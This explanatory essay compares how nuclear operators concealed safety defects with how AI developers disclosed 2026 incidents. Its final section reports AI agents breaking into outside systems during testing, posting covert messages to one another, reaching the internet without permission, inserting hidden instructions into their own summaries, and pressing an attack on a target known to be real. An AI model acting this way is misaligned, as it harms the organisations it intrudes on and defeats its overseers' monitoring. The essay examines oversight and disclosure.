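To apply Dye's argument to a reactor, suppose safety findings are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and an operator has a 50% chance of having one. The operator cannot lie about a finding or prove that it has none. It reveals findings above some threshold T and hides the rest. An operator whose finding is exactly T does equally well by revealing or hiding it, so T must equal the average quality that outsiders expect of a silent operator.

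1. Half of all operators have no finding. Their average quality is 1/2.
2. A further share, T/2, have a finding below T and hide it. Their average quality is T/2.
3. The average over both groups is (1/4 + T²/4) / (1/2 + T/2), which simplifies to (1 + T²) / (2 + 2T).
4. Setting this equal to T gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

The worst 41 per cent of findings stay hidden. Outsiders know the threshold below which operators hide findings, so they lower their rating of every silent operator from 0.5 to 0.41. The hidden findings average 0.21, so the operators hiding them still benefit. This hurts honest operators with no finding, who would be rated at 0.5 if they could prove they had nothing to report. About 29 per cent of the silent operators are hiding something, and outsiders cannot tell which.

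How much an operator hides depends on how likely outsiders think it is that the operator has a finding. If n is the chance that it has none, the threshold in this example is √n / (1 + √n).

| Chance that the operator has a finding | Share of findings that stay hidden |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | The worst 49 per cent |
| 50 per cent | The worst 41 per cent |
| 90 per cent | The worst 24 per cent |
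| 99 per cent | The worst 9 per cent |

The general reason, according to *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), is that silence is more likely to reflect concealment when someone is more likely to have information. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reports that unravelling, in which people disclose everything because silence looks bad, also fails in several related models when nobody else knows how much evidence a person holds and that person cannot prove a lack of it. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller who stays silent about a bad result looks the same as sellers whose tests were inconclusive.

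Dye's distinction helps to explain which technique operators used. Japanese law did not require TEPCO to inspect its core shrouds, so the regulator could not easily tell that a report was missing, and TEPCO could leave cracks out. The NRA did not know that Chubu had many sets of waves to choose from, so it did not ask about the rejected ones. But when outsiders expected a result, leaving it out would have revealed the problem. The law required TEPCO to test its containment for leaks, Metropolitan Edison had to measure its leaks, and BNFL's customer expected pellet measurements. In these cases staff falsified the results.

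An operator may also stay silent because disclosure is expensive, even if outsiders know that it has a finding. In accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, a company reveals a finding only if the gain in its valuation exceeds a fixed cost c. Suppose findings are again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the company stays silent about those below a threshold T. A silent company is then worth T/2 on average. At the threshold, disclosure and silence are worth the same, so T − c = T/2, or T = 2c. A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps the worst 20 per cent of findings hidden. For a reactor, the cost is probably highest for the worst findings, because they are the most likely to cause a long shutdown.

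These models predict more silence about bad news than researchers find. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats both ignorance and expense as a private cost of disclosure that varies between companies, and finds much bad news in managers' earnings forecasts that the classic models rule out. Smith suggests that managers may disclose bad news because they want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear lawsuits if they delay. Nuclear companies also sometimes volunteer bad news, as BNFL did about its pellet measurements and Areva did about the files at Creusot.

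An operator that is legally required to disclose defects may still consider whether to hide them. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, compares disclosure duties to speed limits, which some motorists ignore, and assumes that companies weigh the costs and benefits of obeying. He even finds that companies sometimes withhold more when damages or the chance of detection rise. His analysis concerns American securities law, where the investors who receive damages may also own the company that pays them, so this finding is a poor guide to fines for hiding a cracked pipe.

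### Lighter penalties for self-reporting

Some laws encourage people to report their own violations by reducing the penalty for those who do. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the reduction should be. In their model, an authority examines people with probability p and imposes a penalty s on anyone it finds to have broken the rules. Someone who confesses receives a penalty r instead and avoids the examination. A person who cares only about the expected penalty confesses if r is no more than p × s.

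With a 5 per cent chance of discovery and a penalty of 100, the penalty for those who confess must be at most 5 to make confessing worthwhile. A penalty of exactly 5 deters offenders as much as before, because their expected penalty was already 5, and the authority no longer has to examine the people who have confessed. If examiners miss half of the violations at the plants they examine, the penalty for confessing must fall further, to 2.5.

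Kaplow and Shavell argued that the discount for confessing should shrink as the authority gathers evidence. Otherwise an offender could wait until investigators were close and then confess on the same terms as someone who came forward early. They also observed that actual discounts often seemed too small to persuade people to confess when they had a good chance of never being caught.

Their theory has a limit in the reactor example, because an operator that reports a defect still loses 40 in sales and repairs even if the regulator imposes no penalty. A discount therefore cannot persuade an operator to report a new defect if C alone exceeds the expected cost of hiding it. Persuading it would require a larger F, a higher p or cheaper reporting.

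Leniency is better suited to breaking the lock-in, where hiding one defect makes it harder to report the next. An operator that hid a defect last year loses 140 if it reports another now. If the regulator sets the penalty for the old concealment at only 5, the loss falls to 45, and the threshold for hiding returns from 0.0130 to 0.0035. NISA had good safety reasons to order a shutdown after Hokuriku confessed, but other managers with old secrets could see that the confession had led to a shutdown.

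### How deviations come to seem normal

All these theories assume that people know they are hiding something and weigh the consequences. The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected this kind of explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. The rubber seals in its booster rockets were not supposed to erode. When engineers found erosion after earlier flights, they analysed it, concluded that the seals still had enough safety margin and approved further flights. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, and they began to compare new damage with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design.

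Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, managers mostly followed their organisation's own procedures and did not think they were gambling with lives. In terms of the model, people's estimate of q drifts towards zero, and eventually they stop estimating it. Kaplow and Shavell similarly note that some people fail to report because they don't realise what they have done.

Ten years without an accident are weak evidence that a defect is less dangerous than estimated. A defect with a 0.3 per cent chance of causing an accident each year has about a 97 per cent chance of causing none in ten years. For a defect a tenth as dangerous, that chance is about 99.7 per cent. Ten quiet years therefore do little to show which kind of defect a plant has, but the people who work there may take them as proof that the defect is harmless.

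The copied measurements at Sellafield fit Vaughan's account well, because skipping a tedious check had apparently become routine on several shifts. Her account partly fits how Soviet engineers lost sight of the warning about the RBMK's control rods. The Soviet delegation's silence in Vienna about the same defect looks much more deliberate, since the leadership had discussed the defect weeks earlier.

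Physical disguises and altered dates are also hard to explain as innocent habit. Someone who thinks a crack is harmless may not bother to report it, but they would have no reason to hide it from inspectors behind a metal plate unless they expected the inspectors to object. The false assurances about Davis-Besse and the silence at Shika and Kori also look more like deliberate concealment than habit, because each followed a specific event or request and protected the plant from an immediate cost.

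TEPCO's staff probably acted out of habit when they left shroud cracks out of the records, and out of calculation when they later lied to cover the omissions. A heavier penalty might have discouraged the lies, but it would have done less to prevent the omissions, which many of the staff did not consider seriously wrong.

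## How concealment was discovered and which checks worked

Regulators' routine inspections exposed none of thirteen well-known cases of nuclear concealment. Insiders, scientists abroad, and official orders to search old files each exposed three of them.

| Route of discovery | Case | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower | Leak tests, Three Mile Island | 18 months at most |
| Whistleblower | Cracks and false records, TEPCO | Up to 13 years |
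| Whistleblower | Selected earthquake waves, Hamaoka | About 11 years after the first application |
| Detection abroad | Kyshtym explosion | 19 years to the first public account, 32 to the official admission |
| Detection abroad | Chernobyl explosion | 2 days |
| Detection abroad | Control rod effect omitted in Vienna | About a year |
| Official order | Criticality at Fukushima Daiichi 3 | 28 years |
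| Official order | Criticality at Shika 1 | Nearly 8 years |
| Official order | Manufacturing files, Creusot | Up to 51 years |
| Physical discovery | Corroded reactor head, Davis-Besse | About half a year |
| Internal check, then a newspaper | Copied fuel measurements, Sellafield | About 3 years |
| Release of government papers | Penney report, Windscale | 30 years |
| A city councillor's questions | Power loss, Kori | Just over a month |

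The table includes only concealments that were discovered, so it understates how long concealment lasts. Suppose outsiders have a 5 per cent chance of discovering each hidden defect in any given year, so that a defect stays hidden for 20 years on average. Ten years after operators hid a group of such defects, outsiders will know about only 40 per cent of them, and those will have stayed hidden for about five years on average.

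The table also understates how much inspectors catch. If an inspector finds a bad weld a week after a manager decides not to report it, the result is an ordinary violation notice that few people remember. NRC inspections found 12,170 safety violations between fiscal years 1981 and 1986, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. Some of these might have stayed hidden for years if nobody had looked.

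The cases are better evidence of what kinds of concealment each check can detect. Swedish instruments could measure Soviet fallout, but they could not detect a crack in a Japanese core shroud. Workers at Davis-Besse could hardly miss the cavity once they began repairing the reactor head. Chubu's selection of seismic waves left no physical trace, and the company kept few records of its choices, so the NRA would probably not have learned of the practice unless someone who knew about it had come forward.

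### Violations that inspectors miss

A clean inspection report can mean that a plant has no violations or that the inspector missed them. Suppose 40 of 100 plants have a violation. If inspectors detect half of these, they will write 80 clean reports, and 20 of those will be wrong. If they detect 90 per cent, they will write 64 clean reports, and only 4 will be wrong.

The IAEA's safeguards inspectors aim for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). They can reach that figure by choosing how many containers to measure and how precisely to measure them. Safety inspectors cannot do the same because they have no declared inventory to check.

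In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, the economist Feinstein (1989) tried to estimate how many violations American inspectors missed. He used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections of 17 plants in two of the agency's regions, but the data recorded only the violations that inspectors had found. If inspectors find violations at 20 plants in 100, they may be catching every plant that has them, or 40 plants may have them and the inspectors miss half.

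Feinstein therefore jointly modelled how often a plant breaks the rules, which may depend on its design, age and finances, and how likely a particular inspector is to notice. He also allowed for violations that persist from one inspection to the next. In the simplest version, the chance that an inspector reports a violation is v × d, where v is the chance that the plant has one and d is the chance that this inspector detects it.

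Comparing inspectors helps to separate how common violations are from how often inspectors detect them. If one inspector reports violations in 30 per cent of visits and a colleague reports them in 10 per cent of visits to similar plants, the colleague is presumably missing at least two-thirds of the violations. But the comparison gives only the ratio of their detection rates. The share of plants with violations is 30 per cent if the better inspector detects everything, and 60 per cent if she detects half.

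Feinstein had to make assumptions about the statistical distribution of what he could not observe to get from the ratio to an absolute number. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017) calls these assumptions strong and rather arbitrary because no economic theory supports them. The objection weakens any estimate of the total number of missed violations more than it weakens the finding that detection rates varied among inspectors.

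That variation means a plant's record depends partly on who inspected it. According to a report for the NRC, Feinstein also found that a reactor's technology helped predict violations, but its owner's financial condition and past sanctions did not. This is some evidence against the idea that penalties alone make operators comply. But he studied only 17 plants, so he could easily have missed a moderate effect.

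Finding violations may still make a plant safer. The same report describes a study by Alfred Marcus and colleagues, who found that plants with more major violations in 1984 and 1985 had fewer emergency shutdowns in 1985–87. They thought violation notices draw managers' attention to problems, which managers then correct if they have the money. In Feinstein's models, by contrast, more enforcement was associated with more incidents. Both results could be right, since weak plants receive more violation notices and the notices may also help them improve.

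### Why inspectors miss them

NRC managers have estimated that their inspectors see about 5 per cent of a plant's activities in a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that is often critical of the agency. The group argues that every problem an inspector finds is therefore also evidence that the operator's procedures, supervisors, tests and audits failed to catch it first. If inspectors sample so little, correcting that failure matters more than correcting the problem itself.

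Internal audits often miss problems. When the Union of Concerned Scientists monitored a group of American plants, it found that their internal auditors had not identified any. Workers' mistakes accounted for 35 per cent of the problems the plants reported and poor procedures for 44 per cent, so the auditors should have had plenty to find. TEPCO's audits and Chubu's panel of specialists were no more successful.

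Inspectors can also see a defect without recognising it. Japan's regulator took the cracks at Hamaoka Unit 4 for streaky patterns (The Japan Times). At another plant, Onagawa, the regulator had found no cracks in inspections between 1994 and 1996, so it concluded that the cracks later found there must be recent. They may be, but the regulator's mistake at Hamaoka makes its earlier inspections at Onagawa weaker evidence.

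Over six years, successive NRC inspectors at the Byron plant in Illinois failed to act on corrosion in a cooling-water pipe, which eventually burst. George Mulley, an investigator in the NRC inspector general's office, wrote a report criticising the inspectors and the agency's monitoring of corrosion. His office rewrote it, according to Scientific American's *Whistleblowers Say Nuclear Regulatory Commission Watchdog Is Losing Its Bite*. An agency is less likely to learn why its inspectors missed a problem if it softens criticism of them.

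Differences between inspectors persisted long after Feinstein's study. In 2013 the GAO found that the NRC's regional offices differed in how they identified and resolved findings, and recommended that the agency determine why. The NRC agreed. Differences between the plants may explain some of the variation, but the GAO also noted how much the process relied on professional judgement.

Evidence from another industry suggests that sending more inspectors helps. *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, 2013) examines oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, which inspectors reach by helicopter. When bad weather closed part of a district, inspectors who could not reach their own platforms joined colleagues elsewhere. Team size therefore varied for a reason unrelated to the condition of the platforms being inspected.

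Larger inspection teams issued more sanctions, and more severe ones. An extra inspector may find more violations, and may also help colleagues resist pressure from workers, some of whom reportedly said that a sanction would make them lose their bonus or their job. The drop in accidents after these inspections was large but not statistically significant, so the evidence for better safety is weaker than the evidence for better enforcement.

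### Inspectors who work at the plant

A resident inspector can walk into a control room unannounced, which makes it harder to prepare a plant for a visit. By the mid-1980s the NRC had at least one resident inspector at each of 107 plants. An Associated Press review of enforcement records found that American plants had paid $18.5 million in fines since 1987, averaging more than one fine a week. It also found that inspectors and employees had exposed many of the violations, some only because an inspector happened to appear (Los Angeles Times' *Nation's Nuclear Power Plants Average a Fine a Week in Safety Penalties* (1991)).

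Resident inspectors see a plant's staff every day and depend on them for explanations, so the NRC has had to consider how the inspectors' objectivity changes over time. Moving inspectors regularly reduces the risk that they become too friendly with the staff, but each newcomer has to learn the plant. At a troubled plant, the NRC has also had to weigh the benefit of continuity against a replacement's fresh look.

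Inspectors can also come under pressure from their own managers. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the campaign group Project on Government Oversight (POGO), cites a 1993 report by the NRC's inspector general in which inspectors said they had been dissuaded from finding violations. POGO selected its evidence to show that the NRC gave in to the industry, so the paper does not establish how common this pressure was.

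Even the NRC's critics credit its inspectors with some important discoveries. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in a review of 2010, praised onsite inspectors for outstanding catches at the Oconee, Browns Ferry and Kewaunee plants. David Lochbaum, the group's nuclear engineer, told PBS that inspectors had found inadequate flood protection at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska and made the operator improve it. The Missouri River flooded the site the following summer. The inspectors could find the problem without anyone at the plant admitting to it, because they could compare the barriers with the expected height of the water.

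Davis-Besse shows how an operator's explanation can delay the discovery of a defect despite visible evidence. A photograph from spring 2000 shows rusty streams running down the reactor head, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Inspections*. The operator assumed that water was leaking from above and restarted the reactor. Workers did not find the cavity in the head until almost two years later, although the plant had resident inspectors throughout.

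### Event reports and local scrutiny in France

Regulators also require operators to report certain events. This check costs little and covers the whole plant, but it depends on staff noticing an event and being willing to declare it. In its report for 2010, the French regulator, ASN, criticised Areva's reprocessing plant at La Hague for declaring too few of its incidents (The Connexion's *Nuclear accidents 'under-declared'*). ASN also warns that the number of events a plant declares does not by itself measure its safety, because the number depends on how well the operator complies with the duty to declare them.

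Bizet and colleagues used the French reports to study what makes plant managers declare more events. The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that staff notice and the share of those that the manager declares. Twelve reports could mean that a manager declared all of twelve noticed events or half of twenty-four. A rise in reports could therefore mean that safety got worse or that managers became more honest.

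Every French nuclear plant must have a local commission to monitor it. Elected officials fill at least half the seats, alongside environmental groups, plant unions and experts. The commissions cannot fine anyone, but they question plant managers at public or semi-public meetings, inform residents and sometimes hire independent experts. Their annual budgets ranged from about €4,000 to €198,000.

Local governments may give more money to commissions that distrust their plant, so comparing reports at plants with well-funded and poorly funded commissions would be misleading. The researchers instead used errors in local governments' revenue forecasts. When revenue exceeds the forecast, the commission tends to receive more money for reasons unrelated to the reactor. The data covered 50 reactors between 2008 and 2015, with many years missing, and each reactor reported about 13 events a year on average.

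When a commission's budget rose for this reason, its plant reported more events. An extra €1,000 was associated with about 0.13 more reports per reactor each year, an increase of 1 per cent, although the paper's summary of its results gives €2,000 as the amount for a 1 per cent increase. The number of automatic shutdowns, which the researchers considered impossible to hide, did not change significantly, and neither did the electricity lost to breakdowns. The researchers concluded that managers were declaring more of what happened while running their plants no better or worse.

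The paper's model predicted that giving all the commissions equal budgets, without any extra public money, would have led to 13.6 reports per reactor in 2014 instead of 11.9, or 82 more across 48 reactors.

These results are encouraging but depend on several assumptions. Staff may have noticed more events rather than become more honest about them. Unplanned uses of safety systems fell slightly when budgets rose, which does not quite fit the conclusion that safety stayed the same. Automatic shutdowns may also be easier to hide than the researchers assumed, since TEPCO's staff kept one from 1992 out of the records for 15 years. But a separate study, *Are older nuclear reactors less safe?* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017), also found that local transparency helped to explain how many events French plants declared.

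### Whistleblower protection in Japan

Japan's reporting system for nuclear whistleblowers began badly in 2000, when the ministry passed the name of its first informant to TEPCO.

Japan has since strengthened legal protection for whistleblowers. A general Whistleblower Protection Act took effect in 2006 and made it unlawful to dismiss employees for reporting certain offences. Since June 2022, larger companies have had to run a reporting channel, and the staff who handle reports face a fine if they reveal who made them. A 2025 amendment, which takes effect in December 2026, makes it a crime to dismiss or discipline someone for making a protected report.

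The NRA handled the Hamaoka report of February 2025 more carefully. It received the information under the nuclear reactor regulation law's reporting system, and its staff interviewed both the whistleblower and Chubu (The Japan News' *Japan's Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026)). The NRA normally publishes its dealings with power companies, but it kept these meetings secret to protect the source and investigate the claim, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (2026). The public learned of the case after 11 months, compared with 26 months for the TEPCO case.

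Once the NRA began asking Chubu about the ground motion, the staff responsible could guess what it suspected and rewrite data, even though the source's name was kept secret. They would have had less opportunity to interfere if the NRA had demanded the contractor's original reports at the first meeting in May rather than in October.

Internal reports achieved less. Chubu's management dismissed employees' warnings in 2019 and 2021, leaving the NRA as the only recipient both able and willing to act. Protecting informants from being fired also solves only part of their problem. If five engineers know about a practice, their manager may guess who reported it even if no name leaks, and colleagues can make the informant's life unpleasant without breaking the law.

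This may be why former employees were so important in the older cases. Harold Hartman no longer worked at Three Mile Island when his allegations led to a prosecution, and TEPCO's informant had left GE's subsidiary. Former employees have less to lose, but they may wait years to speak and may no longer have access to the documents.

### Orders to disclose old misconduct

In 2006 and 2007, a general government order to search old records revealed cover-ups that Japanese inspectors had missed for decades. Companies could admit many of them with little legal risk, though the government had not designed the order as a leniency scheme.

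Such an order reveals only what falls within its scope. The 2002 search went back only three years and missed the 199 irregularities that TEPCO admitted after the wider order. A review of the Creusot files limited to the years since 2004 would have missed the oldest files.

An order to disclose past problems also does little to prevent new concealment. Chubu admitted in 2007 that control rods had slipped at its plant, and by 2012 at the latest its engineers were picking favourable sets of earthquake waves. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission recommended in 2007 that power companies accept more review by outside experts and explain the results to the public. The industry already had expert reviews but kept the results private.

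### Peer pressure among operators

In 1979, a presidential commission on Three Mile Island urged the nuclear industry to set its own standards of excellence and evaluate plants against them. American operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and many of its early staff also came from the nuclear navy. Operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989, three years after Chernobyl.

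In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees argued that the nuclear industry policed itself better than most industries because operators were vulnerable to each other's mistakes, which gave executives a reason to put pressure on careless competitors. INPO's confidential rankings directed that pressure at individual executives.

Rees describes how this worked at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years with little success. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a severe letter blaming senior management. The company's president and chairman soon left.

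A regulator can rarely remove a chief executive, so this was an impressive use of peer pressure. But INPO had failed to bring about the change before the NRC closed the plant. Rees himself thought that INPO's influence depended partly on operators' fear that the regulator would act if they ignored their peers.

INPO's reviews also matter to operators because insurers use them. According to the report for the NRC, insurers had little incentive to discover what operators knew about their own risks, partly because federal law limited the industry's liability. INPO's evaluations give its members' insurers an informed opinion that they would struggle to produce themselves, so a poor grade can raise a company's costs without anyone having to prove a violation.

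*Learning by Accident?*, by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, found that the risk of unplanned outages at American plants fell substantially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The paper describes the safety improvements that preceded this fall as led by the NRC. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is difficult to say how much because both organisations were pressing the same plants to improve at the same time.

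Peer review was less effective against hidden defects. INPO evaluated Davis-Besse regularly, but its reviewers did not discover that acid was eating through the reactor head. They faced the same obstacles as the NRC's inspectors. After workers found the corrosion, INPO warned its other members about it.

TEPCO concealed cracks for 13 years after WANO's founding, and other Japanese operators had similar secrets, which gave the companies a reason to protect one another. An executive will press a competitor to correct a weakness that threatens them both, but he may prefer to stay silent if exposing it would lead the regulator to look for the same weakness at his own plant.

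### Candour and repeated failure

A leak provides some evidence for INPO's claim that confidentiality makes plant staff more candid. Public Citizen, a consumer group opposed to nuclear power, obtained what it said were INPO's secret reports on American plants for 1992 and 1993 and compared them with the NRC's public ones. The NRC's reports mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO had identified (Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*). INPO cited 35 problems with operator training and qualification, and the NRC's reports addressed 13.

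The NRC replied that INPO's reviews went beyond safety, so their list would naturally be longer. Public Citizen answered that poorly trained operators could fail to stop a release of radiation in an emergency. Outsiders could not verify that the leaked reports were genuine. If they were, INPO's reviewers were finding many problems, which supports the argument for candour, but people near the plants were hearing about less than half of them.

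The newspaper also reported that INPO had made its findings available to NRC inspectors, so findings kept from the public did not have to be kept from the regulator. This arrangement preserves much of the candour, but residents cannot tell whether the regulator has acted on what it read. At Peach Bottom, INPO's criticisms went unanswered for years before the public knew how bad conditions were.

Outside the United States, the operator often has more control over reviews. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* says that WANO reviews EDF plants at the company's request. EDF hosted three full reviews and five follow-up visits that year. The document names the plants but doesn't give the results. An operator that invites its reviewers is more likely to listen to them, but it also has time to prepare for the visit.

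One compromise would be to publish each plant's overall grade and keep the interviews private. Residents could then see that a plant had received a poor grade three times in a row, and engineers could still speak without being quoted in a newspaper. But a public grade would affect share prices and local politics, so managers would have more reason to argue with the reviewers and coach their staff before the interviews. INPO's grades may be honest partly because few people see them.

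## What AI developers disclose about their own safety problems

AI developers publish long reports on their own safety tests, whereas the public hardly ever sees the reviews that nuclear operators receive from their peers. But the developers usually run the tests, keep the data and decide what to release, so most of the findings are self-reported. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) entered other organisations' computer systems during training or testing, and their developers had to decide whom to tell and when.

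### System cards, risk reports and incident reports

OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, usually publish a system card when they release a major model. The card reports how the company tested the model and what risks it found, including whether the model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance what safeguards they will apply to dangerous models. In May, OpenAI (2026) published another framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

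A risk report is broader than a system card and gives the developer's argument about how dangerous its models are with their safeguards in place. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic published in 2025. Incident reports describe particular failures, and until September 2026 developers mostly issued them case by case.

Outsiders can check some of these disclosures by repeating some of the tests on released models they can access, or by comparing a company's promises with its later documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that OpenAI had treated its model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at that level against misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in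 place before release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disputed the group's interpretation of the framework. Outsiders could find the apparent discrepancy in OpenAI's documents, but only OpenAI knew which safeguards it was using.

Outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, and such a model may never get a system card. Unreleased models carried out OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website, one of the three breaches that Anthropic disclosed, and most of OpenAI's intrusion into the company Hugging Face. System cards for released models would not have warned the affected organisations.

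### A count and its caveat

In August 2026, OpenAI found that an unreleased research model had inserted unrelated instructions into the summaries of its work that it used to continue its tasks. OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The company published the case in September with five others. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs".

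If the model wrote 1,000 summaries, 27 altered ones would be a common fault, but among 100 million they would be extremely rare. The true number could also be higher than 27 because OpenAI could count only the cases it detected, a weakness shared by counts of violations at nuclear plants.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI searched old records with monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. The company says it improved these monitors using what it had learned from the intrusion. They are therefore probably better at finding similar behaviour than new kinds.

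Chains of thought may also become less informative. In September, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that the chains of thought of its next model, Astra, revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour. The result was unflattering, and outsiders could hardly have established it themselves. It also worried the American senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), who objected in a letter to OpenAI that the company was knowingly making changes that could endanger the public and hamper later investigations.

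### When developers knew and whom they told

The table separates the date of each intrusion from the date the developer recognised it. All dates are in 2026.

| Developer and system entered | Event | Developer knew | Those affected told | Made public | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | From 11 July, with earlier signs in May | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
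| OpenAI, German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before September, exact date unknown | Unknown | Early September | Reuters, citing outside researchers |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Earliest in April | 24 July | 27 July, except one not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
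| Meta, outside systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 26 August | Meta |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, reported the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it with its own agents. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and staff found the connection the next day. The company told Hugging Face and announced its involvement by 21 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

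But some OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another on a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. As at a nuclear company, "OpenAI knew" is true of only some employees. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, reports that OpenAI conceded some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

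Anthropic was slower to discover its breaches but told those affected soon afterwards. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, found three breaches the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July, according to Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

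The earliest breach had gone unnoticed for about three months. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that neither it nor Irregular, the company running the tests with it, had known that the test computers were connected to the internet. If this is correct, Anthropic failed to monitor its own tests adequately, but it did not conceal the breaches during those months, because it did not know about them.

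Anthropic also said the breaches were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. This argument is reasonable, but it also serves Anthropic's interests. By the company's own account, one model continued its attack after recognising that its target was probably real.

Much less is known about Meta. In the weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, it said that its models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported their incidents months after they happened. The companies may have discovered the incidents late, disclosed them late, or both.

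### The Medicare breach

OpenAI was late in both ways after an agent entered a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Some early accounts, including KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), dated the breach to 18 July. Documents the government tabled in parliament in November place it early on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco.

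OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after a retrospective review of what the company described as billions of agent runs. OpenAI took at least another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Agency staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

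The Australian government also caused delays. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, but the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until 19 September. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it and criticised how it had done so.

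OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company needs time to search billions of runs and work out what an agent did, but OpenAI could have warned the agency while it was still checking, and the agency's own server logs could have helped. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted this at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, saying the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports.

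Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing its records. A company that wanted to hide everything would be unlikely to search its own records at such expense and then write to victims who had noticed nothing.

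OpenAI's incentives had changed since June, however. By late August, outside researchers were looking for traces of AI agents on public websites, so staying silent had become riskier. OpenAI emailed Services Australia five days after publicly acknowledging the German wiki incident. The timing may be a coincidence, and the company had begun its review before the wiki story appeared.

Anthropic told the same inquiry that it was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites. The statement is useful but limited, because Anthropic had not known about its own three breaches until it looked for them. In the United States, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters in late September that the agency was investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

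### The German wiki

The clearest case of late disclosure concerns DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, OpenAI's agents allegedly made more than 15,000 edits to the site and used it to exchange messages. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the activity in late August.

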